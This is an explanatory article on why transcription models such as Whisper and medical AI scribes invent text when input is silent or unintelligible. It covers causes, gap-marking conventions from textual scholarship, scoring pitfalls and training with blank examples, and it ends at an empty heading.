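# Training transcription and perception models to mark missing or unintelligible input instead of guessing

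## What goes wrong when input is missing or unreadable

Transcription models turn recorded speech into text, and related perception models do the same for scanned pages, handwriting and photographs. The better ones come close to professional transcribers on clear input. But when given silence, a blank page or a smeared line of handwriting, they often write fluent words that nothing in the input supports instead of leaving a gap. Researchers usually call this hallucination, but that word also covers many other failings of language models, so *invented text* is a more exact name.

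When a recording contains only the faint hum of an empty room, the correct transcript is empty. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that is still widely used by developers, may instead return "thank you for watching". Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran 42 such clips through Whisper large-v3 and got words on 61.9% of them. On the rest, it still produced something, if only a full stop. The user who started the forum thread *Whisper output for an empty audio* got the word "you" from empty files of every length from one second to twenty, and "Thank you" from birdsong.

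### How the model writes

Whisper has two halves. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of vectors. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes a design in which the software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, and a neural network then condenses those measurements into the vectors. An image encoder does the equivalent with patches of pixels.

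The decoder produces the text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol. At each step the decoder uses the encoder's numbers and the text it has already written to compute a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z_i is the logit of token i, that token's probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. In the simplest setting, the software appends the token with the highest logit and repeats the step until it selects the end token, a special symbol that stops the process. The transcript is then empty only if the end token has the highest logit at the first step.

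Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". A language model has a language prior, meaning expectations about which texts are likely before any evidence comes in. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given the audio is proportional to the text's prior probability times the probability of that audio if someone had spoken the text. Whisper does not compute the two factors separately, but the rule is still a fair guide. Suppose, with made-up figures, that "thank you" has a prior of 0.02 and "the invoice is late" a prior of 0.00001. If somebody clearly says the second sentence, the audio may be a million times more likely under it, which makes it 500 times more probable than "thank you". If the audio is only a room's hum, it is equally likely under both, so "thank you" is 2,000 times more probable. The calculation favours an empty transcript only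 if training has made one likely too.

OpenAI's decoding code also makes the model less likely to return an empty transcript. In maxmax20160403's copy of it, *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, a default option sets the logit of the end token to minus infinity at the first position, which makes its probability zero. Documentation quoted in another forum thread, *When using Whisper, pipeline notifies that generation_config default values have been modified*, describes the same default in Hugging Face's version. Without timestamps, the model must therefore write at least one token before it can stop, which may partly explain why Zolkepli got some output on every clip. With timestamps, the first token is a time code, and the model can stop right after it.

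Whisper can also discard segments that appear to contain no speech. Before any text appears, the decoder computes the probability of a special "no speech" token, which the software reports as the no-speech score. By default, the software discards a segment only if this score is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) points out that invented text often has high token probabilities and a low no-speech score, so the software keeps it.

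### Conditions of the input and kinds of error

A model should avoid guessing in three situations. *Missing input* contains no message, such as silence from an empty room, a blank page, an image the user forgot to attach, or a holiday photograph where there should have been an invoice. *Wholly unreadable input* contains a message, but none of its words can be recovered, as when a passing train drowns out a remark. In *partly readable input*, only some of the words or characters can be made out.

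For silence, the right output is an empty transcript. When a remark is drowned out, the model should write a gap mark, because an empty transcript would lead a reader to conclude that nobody spoke. A gap mark is any explicit sign that something could not be read or heard, such as "[inaudible]". For partly readable input, the model should write the words it can recover and put gap marks where words are missing. Real recordings also mix these conditions. When a clear sentence is followed by a long pause, for example, a recogniser may transcribe the sentence perfectly and then invent another one to fill the pause.

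Invented text also differs from an ordinary recognition error, in which the model gets something wrong that is there. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, give the example of "the sky" being transcribed as "this guy". In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 speech models and asked people to judge badly wrong transcripts. When a model turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", the judges did not count it as a hallucination, since one can hear where it came from. They did count it as a hallucination when a model turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you."

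The standard measure of accuracy, the word error rate, does not reflect this difference. It is the number of words a model substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct reference transcript. In a study of Whisper, one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", which has two substitutions in six words, a word error rate of 33%. It then added a sentence nobody had said, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Those nine insertions bring the rate to 11/6, or 183%. The character error rate is calculated the same way but counts characters, which suits languages such as Chinese or Thai that put no spaces between words. It is also less affected by near misses. If the only mistake had been "pack" for "pick", the word error rate would be 1/6 but the character error rate would be only 1/32, counting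 spaces.

Word error rate divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference transcript, so it is undefined for a silent recording. Researchers instead measure the share of silent clips on which the model writes anything. When the recording does contain speech, the rate doesn't distinguish invented words from omitted ones. Writing "Thank you" in place of "ripped ocean jumper" scores 100%, the same as leaving a blank. Inventions also have little effect on the rate in a long transcript. In one of a thousand words, the invented sentence about the mixing bowl adds less than one percentage point. Atwany and colleagues therefore warn that a low word error rate may conceal dangerous inventions.

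### Two early studies

The peanut butter example comes from *Careless Whisper* (2024), the first study to measure the problem on a large scale. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran Whisper on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury, often a stroke, and tends to make speech slow and halting. They took 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, from a research archive of interviews, with 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

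The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's service in April 2023 and again in May, because they had noticed that invented words tend to change between runs while genuine ones stay much the same. They used a program to pick out segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and ran longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. They found invented text in 187 segments, 1.4% of the total. Some segments failed in both runs, so there were 312 faulty transcripts, and the researchers judged the invention harmful in 38% of them. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as thanking viewers or sending them to a website, in 8%. One speaker described a boy about to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added a "terror knife" and a number of people killed.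 Fortune (2024) reported another case from the same research, in which a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady" and Whisper added that they were Black.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap to pauses. They ran a voice activity detector, a small separate model that decides which parts of a recording contain speech, and found that 41% of the aphasic group's recorded time was non-vocal, against 15% for the controls. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, schooling and the number of words spoken, a larger non-vocal share was associated with higher odds of invented text. But among speakers with aphasia, the segments with invented text were on average 42.4% non-vocal and the others 40.6%, so pauses are of little use for predicting which segments will fail.

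The figure of 1.4% is probably too low, because the method misses any invented text that was identical in both runs, as stock phrases are most likely to be. The figure also describes the service in the spring of 2023. When the researchers retried the 187 segments that December, only 12 still produced invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI because they found nothing comparable when they ran the same segments through five competitors' products. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which biased the comparison, and later results suggest that other developers' recognisers have the problem too. On a test set of noise for which the correct output is nothing, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of invented text of 25.2% for both Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for FunASR, all of which are newer than Whisper.

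Barański and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech, so that any word in the output counted as invented. They gathered sound files, mostly from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube clips, and removed everything tagged as speech, voices, singing or music. They then added some artificial noise and pure silence, for a total of 301,317 files. The model wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

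The model often invented the same phrases. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of the invented outputs, "thanks for watching" 10.32%, and "subtitles by the amara org community" about 0.5%. There were 41,231 different outputs, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once covered two thirds of the cases. In 9.1% of the cases, the model also looped, writing the same fragment over and over.

The invented text sometimes reflects the sound. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists a barking dog transcribed as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn transcribed as "the train is coming up", though a jackhammer was transcribed as "thank you". Usually the sound seems to matter less than one would expect. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6%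 at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. Under a third of these invented transcripts matched what Whisper had written for the same sound at its original length.

The study also added non-speech sound before the speech, after it or on both sides in 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly. With thirty-second additions, 44.5% of the transcripts contained looping or a known stock phrase. None of the transcripts of the same speech without added sound contained either.

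### Causes

Those stock phrases seem to come from the training data. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts, and many such transcripts are subtitles. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) relays a discussion among users who found that complete silence produced a credit to a translator named Nancy Qunqar in Arabic and a credit to the broadcaster ZDF in German. The users' explanation is that subtitlers often put their names at the end of a video, where the sound is music, applause or nothing. A model trained on such pairs learns to associate silence with credits.

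Outsiders cannot count these pairs in Whisper's own data, but other collections show that they are common. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a filter for Swiss broadcast subtitles that removed 26,257 pairs of subtitle and audio, roughly 8% of the total, because more than half of the audio was silent. It removed another 2,362 because the text consisted of credits, music cues and similar material. *OLMoASR* (2025), an open effort to train speech recognisers on web data, also mentions transcripts that are incomplete or out of sync with the audio. The clearest evidence that such mismatches teach a model to invent text comes from Whisper's development at OpenAI. Radford and colleagues noticed that the model wrote plausible but nearly always wrong names for the people speaking. Many training transcripts included the speaker's name, which one can seldom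 infer from thirty seconds of audio. Briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without names removed the behaviour.

Experiments by Barański and colleagues suggest that transcription models have both a general tendency to fall back on likely text when the evidence is weak and a specific learned link between silence and closing phrases. When they padded speech with silence, 67.5% of the faulty transcripts contained a stock phrase, compared with only 21.6% when they padded it with other sounds, where most of the faults were loops.

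A second cause is that few training examples have an empty correct transcript. Radford and colleagues included segments without speech at a reduced rate and trained the model to output the no-speech token for them. In ordinary use, the software reads that token's probability and then makes the decoder continue to the transcription step regardless. If the training data followed the published format strictly, the only silent clips that reached that step in training were those with a subtitle attached, so the decoder never practiced leaving the transcript empty.

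Models derived from Whisper may have even fewer training examples with empty transcripts. Zolkepli argues that developers who train a smaller model on Whisper's transcripts start from corpora cut to the stretches where someone speaks, which also hide the failure from anyone who tests on them, and then filter out invented text. This leaves the new model with almost none. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) adds 100 hours of audio without speech or text for this reason, but presents the explanation only as a hypothesis.

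The third cause is that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for writing "I cannot read this". Training raises the probability of whatever the reference transcript contains, and reference transcripts rarely mark gaps. With the usual scoring, a guess also never does worse than a gap mark, because a mark in place of a word is penalized as much as a wrong word, while a lucky guess isn't penalized.

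### Why silence is not enough

Making a speech recogniser quieter is easy, but it then tends to drop real speech too. *Abstention* means that a model writes a gap mark, an empty output or a statement that it declines to answer, instead of guessing. It is *false abstention* when the input was readable. Zolkepli compared three of OpenAI's Whisper models with two that the Malaysian group Mesolitica had trained further on Malay, using a mix that included non-speech audio. The quietest of the five, a Mesolitica model, wrote words on 16.7% of the room-tone clips, against 61.9% for Whisper large-v3, and on 9.3% of clips with other non-speech sounds, against 89.9%. But it wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips that contained repeated speech, and it recovered only 41.1% of a set of real spoken phrases, where large-v3 recovered 69.8%. Across the five models, those that wrote over non-speech sound more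 often also tended to recover more real phrases, with a correlation of +0.63.

Five models are very few for a correlation. The phrases also covered 83 languages, so some of the loss probably comes from specialising in Malay rather than from quietness. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala provide a cleaner comparison because they left the weights of large-v3 unchanged. While the model ran, they subtracted from the decoder's internal activity the directions that distinguish non-speech clips for which Whisper invented text from those it correctly left blank. On held-out environmental sounds, the share of clips with invented text fell from 44.25% to 1.50%, but on clear audiobook readings, the share of speech rejected as silence rose from 0.04% to 10.50%. A milder version, which intervened only when the no-speech score was already somewhat raised, left invented text on 8.38% of the sounds and rejected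 2.86% of the readings.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping rejected segments for a person to check, which reduces the harm from a false abstention but takes that person's time. Rejecting a whole segment is still a poor way to handle partly readable input. In the recording about the umbrella, Whisper transcribed every word correctly until the speaker stopped, then added killings the speaker never mentioned. Blanking the segment would have removed the correct words along with the invented ones.

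## Choosing the marks and keeping them in the transcript

Before developers can train a model to stop guessing, they have to decide what it should write instead.

### What the model can write

An empty output is the simplest choice and is correct for a silent recording, but it works badly when only a few words are missing. Suppose a doctor says "you should not take aspirin" and a slamming door covers the third word. If the model leaves that word out, the transcript reads "you should take aspirin", and the reader has no reason to suspect a gap.

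A *placeholder* is a single special token that stands for a stretch of input the model could not recover, as in "you should [gap] take aspirin". In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added one to Whisper's vocabulary and trained the model to use it. Their placeholder can stand for any number of words, and their scoring method merges neighbouring placeholders into one, so it shows where a gap is but not how long it lasts. Length can matter a good deal, because a third of a second of lost speech might be the word "not", while twenty seconds might be most of a patient's medical history. Some human transcribers therefore write down the duration. In one study's *Transcribing Conventions*, "(1.7#)" means 1.7 seconds of speech that nobody could make out. Software that already produces timestamps could add the same information with little extra work.

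The placeholder should also never occur in ordinary text. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grade characters by legibility and have their model replace unreadable ones with a space. If a blot covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", the result looks like two words, "Beau" and "ful". In an account number, a reader could easily mistake the space for normal formatting.

Typed marks also record why something is missing. *All About Tags!*, a guide for commercial transcribers, has separate tags for inaudible words, people talking over each other, foreign speech, music and silence. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies recordings and transcripts to speech researchers, uses different brackets for sounds the speaker makes (such as coughs), background noise, distortion and unintelligible speech.

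Knowing the cause is useful if someone can act on it. When two people spoke at once, separate microphone channels may show what each of them said, and when a photograph is out of focus, someone can take another. But the model has to identify the cause, and it may get that wrong even when it was right to abstain. The people labelling its training data also have to agree on the categories. OneForma's *General Transcription Guidelines* (2020) give labellers one "unknown" tag for both unintelligible and foreign speech. A model trained on those labels cannot learn the difference between a mumbled sentence and a clear one in Polish. It could still learn to separate speech from noise, because OneForma reserves the tag for unintelligible passages with "obvious human speech".

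A transcript can include the best guess at an unclear word and mark it as uncertain. In one University of Chicago project, transcribers who can't tell whether a parent said "did" or "could" choose the likelier word from context and put it in parentheses, as in "(did) you pick up your toys?" The reader gets a usable sentence and knows which word is in doubt. Someone still has to decide how much doubt warrants a mark, which for a model means setting confidence thresholds.

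Finally, the model can decline in a sentence, such as "The image you sent is blank." This suits a chat assistant, because the user learns what went wrong and can try again. It is a poor fit for a transcript, because a program will have trouble finding a sentence whose wording may vary, and a reader may mistake it for part of the document.

### Damaged, lost and restored text

Editors of manuscripts and inscriptions have worked on this problem for much longer than software developers. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains a standard for marking up texts so that computers can process them. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* gives an example from the only manuscript of the Elder Edda, a collection of Old Norse poems, where rubbing has damaged the last three letters of the word *daga*.

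An editor who can still clearly read the three letters tags them as `damage`. A less confident editor uses `unclear`. An editor who cannot read them at all, but accepts a conjecture by the scholar Finnur Jónsson, tags them as `supplied` and credits him. If nobody can read the letters and the editor does not want to supply any, the editor puts an empty `gap` in their place, as with four letters in the next line of the poem.

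In the first three cases, the reader sees the same word, but the evidence for it differs. `damage` means the letters are on the page. `supplied` means they come from Jónsson, so a scholar who finds his reasoning weak knows there is no other support for them in the manuscript. Without that distinction, someone studying medieval spelling might count a modern scholar's letters as a scribe's.

TEI also lets editors record the reason for a gap, its size, their confidence in a reading and the person responsible for it. They can measure the size in any practical unit. In one example, Max Beerbohm inked over about ten centimetres of a manuscript, and in another, three words above Sydney Smith's signature are illegible.

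The Leiden conventions draw similar distinctions with printed signs, and editors of inscriptions and papyri have used them for over 80 years. In IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, square brackets enclose letters that damage destroyed and the editor restored. If the editor cannot restore them, the brackets contain only an estimate of how many are missing. A dot under a letter marks it as uncertain. EpiDoc, which adapts TEI's standard to ancient documents, describes such letters as "ambiguous outside of context", meaning that the surviving ink fits more than one letter and the editor chose between them using the surrounding words. Eastern Necropolis of Concordia's *Krummrey-Panciera & EpiDoc Encoding* also lists a cross for each letter whose traces are too faint to identify.

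To compare some of these schemes, imagine a handwritten note that read "Send the parcel to Marion at 14 Mill Lane." Rain has washed away "Marion" completely and left only traces of the last three letters of "Mill".

| Scheme | Transcript | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Single placeholder | Send the parcel to [gap] at 14 [gap] Lane. | Position |
| Transcriber's tags | Send the parcel to [illegible] at 14 (Mill) Lane. | Position, type of problem, best guess |
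| Leiden signs | Send the parcel to [ .. c. 6 .. ] at 14 Mịḷḷ Lane. | Position, length, best guess, which letters are doubtful |
| TEI | `Send the parcel to <gap reason="illegible" agent="water" quantity="6" unit="letter"/> at 14 M<unclear reason="damage">ill</unclear> Lane.` | All of these, and the cause |

The placeholder version discards a legible "M" that might have been enough for a postman to make the delivery. The TEI version keeps the most information, but a model would have to write the markup token by token and could make an error at any point. For most purposes, it is probably better for the model to write a short mark and for other software to add the length and location from a recording's timestamps or an image's coordinates.

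### Whether to offer a restoration

An editor who finds Marion's name in an address book can restore it, which helps readers. In a similar example from TEI, another copy of Sydney Smith's letter preserves the illegible words as "very humble Servt", so the editor supplies them and cites the copy. The editor may also be better placed to guess than readers, because the editor knows the handwriting and the period. A label shows readers that the text was restored, and it can also show how certain the restoration is. In *Editorial restoration* (Tupman and Bodard, 2026), a restoration with low certainty gets a question mark inside its brackets.

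The argument for a bare gap is that a restoration without such evidence is only a guess. Guidance hosted by TEI limits `supplied` to text that an editor can reconstruct with some certainty, and otherwise recommends a gap with an estimate of its size. In *Non-Speech Notation*, the transcription company Parrot asks its transcribers to look up names and addresses they can't quite hear. If that fails, they should write "unintelligible" instead of "making up something that you think it could have been". Parrot wants them to use the tag sparingly, since clients dislike transcripts full of them.

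The argument for leaving a gap is stronger for a transcription model than for an editor, because the model seldom has a second copy to consult. If no trace of the word survives in the audio, the model's guess comes entirely from the language prior. Huang and colleagues also warn that plausible errors may make reviewers less vigilant because the errors are so easy to read.

A restoration is also riskier than a gap mark if its label gets lost. Without the brackets, "Send the parcel to [Marion]" reads normally but misstates what the page shows. Losing a gap mark does harm too, as the aspirin example shows, but it often leaves a broken sentence that a reader may notice, such as "Send the parcel to at 14 Mill Lane". A reasonable rule is for the model to offer a marked reading where some trace of the word survives, and to mark a gap where none does. If users want full restorations, the software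 can store them separately from the transcript.

### Where marks disappear

A mark is useful only if it reaches the reader, and the standard software for speech recognition can remove it at several points.

The first is the decoder. OpenAI trained Whisper on raw transcripts with little standardisation, so any bracketed notes in the subtitles could have remained in the training text. But by default, the decoding software stops the model from writing such notes by blocking a list of tokens for "non-speech annotations". According to Mintlify's documentation of the code, the list includes speaker tags such as "[DAVID]", stage directions such as "(SPEAKING FOREIGN LANGUAGE)", music notes and various brackets. *Filter out non_speech_tokens in suppressed tokens* (jordimas, 2024) brought the same default to faster-whisper, a popular reimplementation, to keep irrelevant text out of transcripts.

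Whisper cannot write an opening bracket. This restriction is sensible, since most users do not want "[DAVID]" in front of every sentence, but it also means that a developer can train the model to write "[inaudible]" and never see it in the output.

Blocking a token may even produce invented text, because the probabilities of the remaining tokens are scaled up to add up to one. Suppose that on a clip of music the model gives a probability of 0.60 to an opening bracket, the start of "[MUSIC]", and 0.15 to "Thank". Blocking the bracket raises the probability of "Thank" to 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. If no other permitted token has a higher probability, the transcript begins with "Thank".

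Developers can edit the list. One Whisper configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also blocked single quotation marks and hyphens until a contributor took them off the list in *Allow single quotes "'" and hyphens "-"*. A new placeholder token avoids the problem because it is not on the list. However, many programs skip special tokens when they convert a model's output into text, so developers may need to make an exception for the placeholder.

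The next obstacle is scoring. Two transcripts can differ in spelling and formatting without either being wrong, so researchers usually standardise both before they count errors. The normaliser that Radford and colleagues released with Whisper deletes anything in square brackets or parentheses. Suppose the reference is "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and the model writes "the patient is allergic to [inaudible]". Normalisation removes the mark, and the score is one error in six words. A model that left the word out without a mark or wrote "aspirin" would get the same score. Developers who choose between models by this score have no reason to prefer the one that marks its gaps. The normaliser would also delete a correct reading in parentheses, such as "(penicillin)", so the word would count as missing.

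Other scoring rules damage marks differently. In *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) recorded 57 mock consultations between doctors and actors and used them to test speech recognisers, removing all punctuation from both the human and the automatic transcripts before scoring. Under that rule, "[inaudible]" would become "inaudible", as if somebody had said the word, and "(penicillin)" would lose the parentheses that mark it as doubtful.

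Normalising changes the scores too much for researchers to stop doing it. *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports that an English normaliser lowered the word error rate of Whisper's large model on cockpit speech from 68.49% to 52.08%. It is safer to replace each gap mark with a made-up word that the normaliser will leave alone, and then count those words separately.

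Scholarly editions lose marks as well. Menota, an archive of medieval Nordic texts, offers up to three versions of a text, and the most polished one keeps unclear and supplied words but drops the markup that identifies them. Patrimonium's *EpiDoc Converter* turns Leiden signs into TEI markup, but users are asked to delete all question marks first, so "[Marion(?)]" would become a restoration with no sign of doubt. Under its *Epigraphic conventions*, InsAph shows uncertain letters in green because the usual dots do not display well on every screen. Printing the text restores the dots, but copying the green letters into a plain text file removes the warning.

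The best remedy is EpiDoc's, which is to record the distinction between lost, damaged and restored text in the underlying data and let each publisher decide how to display it. A speech recogniser could do the same by storing a list of gaps, with their start and end times, next to the transcript. The gap would then still be recorded if a later program deleted its bracket from the text.

### What medical scribes do with gaps

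Many transcripts now go to a language model before anyone reads them. Sometimes the model corrects the text, as in *The Sound of Healthcare* (2024), which uses language models to improve automatic transcripts of the PriMock57 consultations. A model that replaces improbable words with probable ones may well treat "[inaudible]" as an error. In other products, the model writes a summary, and it can drop the mark or guess at the missing words.

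AI scribes are a widely used example. They draft the clinical note from a medical consultation, and a doctor is supposed to check and sign it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. One AI model proposed possible errors, two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3%.

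That percentage depends heavily on how strict the review is. On a sample of 115 notes, the original procedure found errors in 27.8%, while a more lenient reviewer, told to keep anything a reasonable person would want corrected, found them in 96.5%. The individual findings are more reliable. One author, a doctor, upheld 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

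In two cases, scribes filled gaps in the audio with invented details. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the invented allergy could have led them to withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

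Fox and colleagues confirmed 93 findings of invented names or sexes, which they estimate came from about 49 distinct errors. The missing information was sometimes inaudible and sometimes never mentioned. The researchers did not count how often the scribes correctly left such details blank, so the figures do not show how likely a scribe is to invent a missing detail. A scribe connected to a patient's record would also have less need to guess. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

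One product in the study, Scribe A, received written transcripts, so its mistakes cannot be mishearings. It still described several patients as female when nobody had mentioned their sex. In 53 findings, it left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. When a doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, Scribe A recorded the splint as applied. Better speech recognition would not prevent such errors, because a language model can invent or omit details even when the transcript is correct.

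Scribes B and C received audio, which makes their errors harder to trace. A mishearing would naturally explain how the prescribed skin cream Cetraben became the allergy drug cetirizine. The summary step almost certainly added the physical examination findings to the note of a telephone consultation, because the call contained no examination to mishear. The aspirin allergy and "Gemzar" could have come from either step. The recogniser may have written a word where the speech was inaudible, or it may have left a gap that the language model filled. Errors appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes and in 40.4% and 42.3% of the other two products' notes. This difference does not measure how much recognition contributes, because the products differ in other ways, and Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them.

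Patients' reports are consistent with these findings but provide less evidence about gaps. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began its research after patients reported errors in their records, according to its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes some of the cases Healthwatch had collected by August 2026. One scribe replaced a drug with another that had a similar name, which again suggests a mishearing. Another omitted a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription, which is more likely a failure of summary. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. In a fourth case, the scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that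 the test had ruled out. That error could have arisen in either transcription or summary. These are individual complaints, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, and none clearly involves an inaudible passage.

Tests elsewhere found that AI scribes both invented and omitted information. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) covers a review of tests in which Ontario-approved scribes processed simulated consultations. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), 9 of the 20 scribes fabricated information, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed important details about mental health. It also describes a trial at UC Davis Health in which doctors checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported 64 accidental omissions and 41 hallucinations.

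A second AI model can catch some of these errors, but it is much better at noticing additions than omissions. Fox and colleagues report that, in a companion study, AI reviewers compared notes with transcripts. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 at recognising notes with something missing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Such a reviewer might therefore notice if a scribe replaced "[inaudible]" with "aspirin", but would be less likely to notice if the note omitted the allergy question.

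## Training speech recognisers to write nothing when nobody speaks

When nobody speaks, a recogniser only has to end the transcript before writing a word. Developers can train it to do this on recordings without speech, each paired with an empty transcript, but the training must not make it worse at transcribing real speech.

### How to build an empty example

Training compares the model's predictions with a reference transcript one token at a time. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For a clip of room hum, the correct token is the end token. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.01 as the model's probability for that token rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

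A Whisper transcript opens with four prompt tokens, which mark the start, name the language, set the task to transcription and turn timestamps off. Zolkepli leaves these four out of the loss, so a blank clip is scored only on the end token, while a spoken sentence is also scored on each of its own tokens. Blank clips still carry a language token, so the model has to learn to write nothing in any language a user might select. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) assigned languages to the blank clips at random when training Canary-1B-v2, to cover every language combination (*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*).

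Developers also have to lift Whisper's default ban on starting its output with an end token. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, found that lifting the ban alone did not change how often an unmodified Whisper wrote words over noise. But the ban can prevent a model that has learned to write nothing from doing so, and a developer who leaves it in place may wrongly conclude that the training failed.

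Zolkepli's training set has 59 blank clips of room tone, 7,170 of music, 16,983 of other sounds from a collection with human-checked labels, and 3,656 real recordings that had made a model fail. Giving an empty transcript to a clip that contains words teaches the model to ignore speech. The music carries this risk because its source does not record which tracks have vocals.

Developers can also generate the input artificially. In *Ichigo*, Dao, Vu and Ha (2025) describe a voice assistant that converts speech into 25 sound tokens per second, drawn from a set of 512. They found it hard to collect enough environmental noise, so they used random sequences of sound tokens instead, reasoning that almost no such sequence is meaningful speech. They matched the lengths of these sequences to those of real questions, which kept the model from using length as a clue. Because Ichigo holds conversations,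 the correct output for inaudible input was a text reply, which another language model wrote. This method can produce a practically unlimited number of examples, but a real fan or a passing lorry probably does not produce random tokens, so a model might learn to reject random sequences and still respond to real noise as if it were speech.

None of these clips contains any speech, whereas in the umbrella recording the error came only after the speaker had stopped. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple way to train a model for that case. The developers pad a spoken clip with digital silence, add noise to the whole clip and leave the transcript unchanged. The model is therefore penalised if it writes anything for the padding, which contains only noise.

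Developers vary widely in the share of blank examples they use. Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) made them 1% of the training samples in *CrisperWhisper*. Sekoyan and colleagues used 36,000 hours out of about 1.7 million, or 2%. Dao and colleagues chose 0.5% for Ichigo's last training stage, because the assistant began to refuse clear questions when they used more. Zolkepli used 77%, and one method described below trains only on blank examples. The right share presumably depends on how long the training lasts and how much of the model it can change.

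Training with a small share of blank clips has had little direct testing. Wagner and colleagues ran their model on the aphasia recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues had found Whisper inventing text. They found no harmful inventions, though the model looped on 10 recordings. But it is hard to tell from this result how much the 1% share of blank clips contributed, because Wagner and colleagues also made several other changes, and OpenAI's service had already stopped failing on most of those recordings by the end of 2023.

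### What speech corpora leave out

Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven corpora to measure how much invented text goes unnoticed when a corpus is trimmed to speech. A clip counted as a failure if the model wrote the same token at least six times in a row, or wrote words where a voice activity detector found no speech. The failure rate was 54.70% on AudioSet, whose clips are not trimmed to speech, but only 0.41% on GigaSpeech, a corpus of podcasts and YouTube videos cut into spoken segments. On a corpus of carefully selected read speech, one of the 8,000 clips failed.

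Zolkepli attributes the difference between AudioSet and GigaSpeech to how the audio was cut. That is probably only part of the reason, since AudioSet is a catalogue of sounds and would include many clips of engines and animals however it was cut.

Developers also lose evidence when they train a new model on Whisper's transcripts. *Granary* (2025) describes a corpus in 25 European languages that NVIDIA made by running Whisper large-v3 on a little over a million hours of audio. Filtering reduced it to 643,000 hours. Some of the filters discard clips whose transcripts contain phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Zolkepli objects that these are the clips that could show a new model where Whisper was wrong.

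Zolkepli's objection holds only if developers throw away the clips they filter out. Sekoyan and colleagues took 36,000 hours of blank audio that Granary's filtering steps had removed and put it back into the training data with empty transcripts, partly to counter any habits the new model might pick up from Whisper. Filtering alone does not always hurt either. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the developers of Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, that it invents less on long recordings than Whisper does. That finding does not cover recordings without any speech, which are the subject of Zolkepli's objection.

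### Adding the suppressed phrases back

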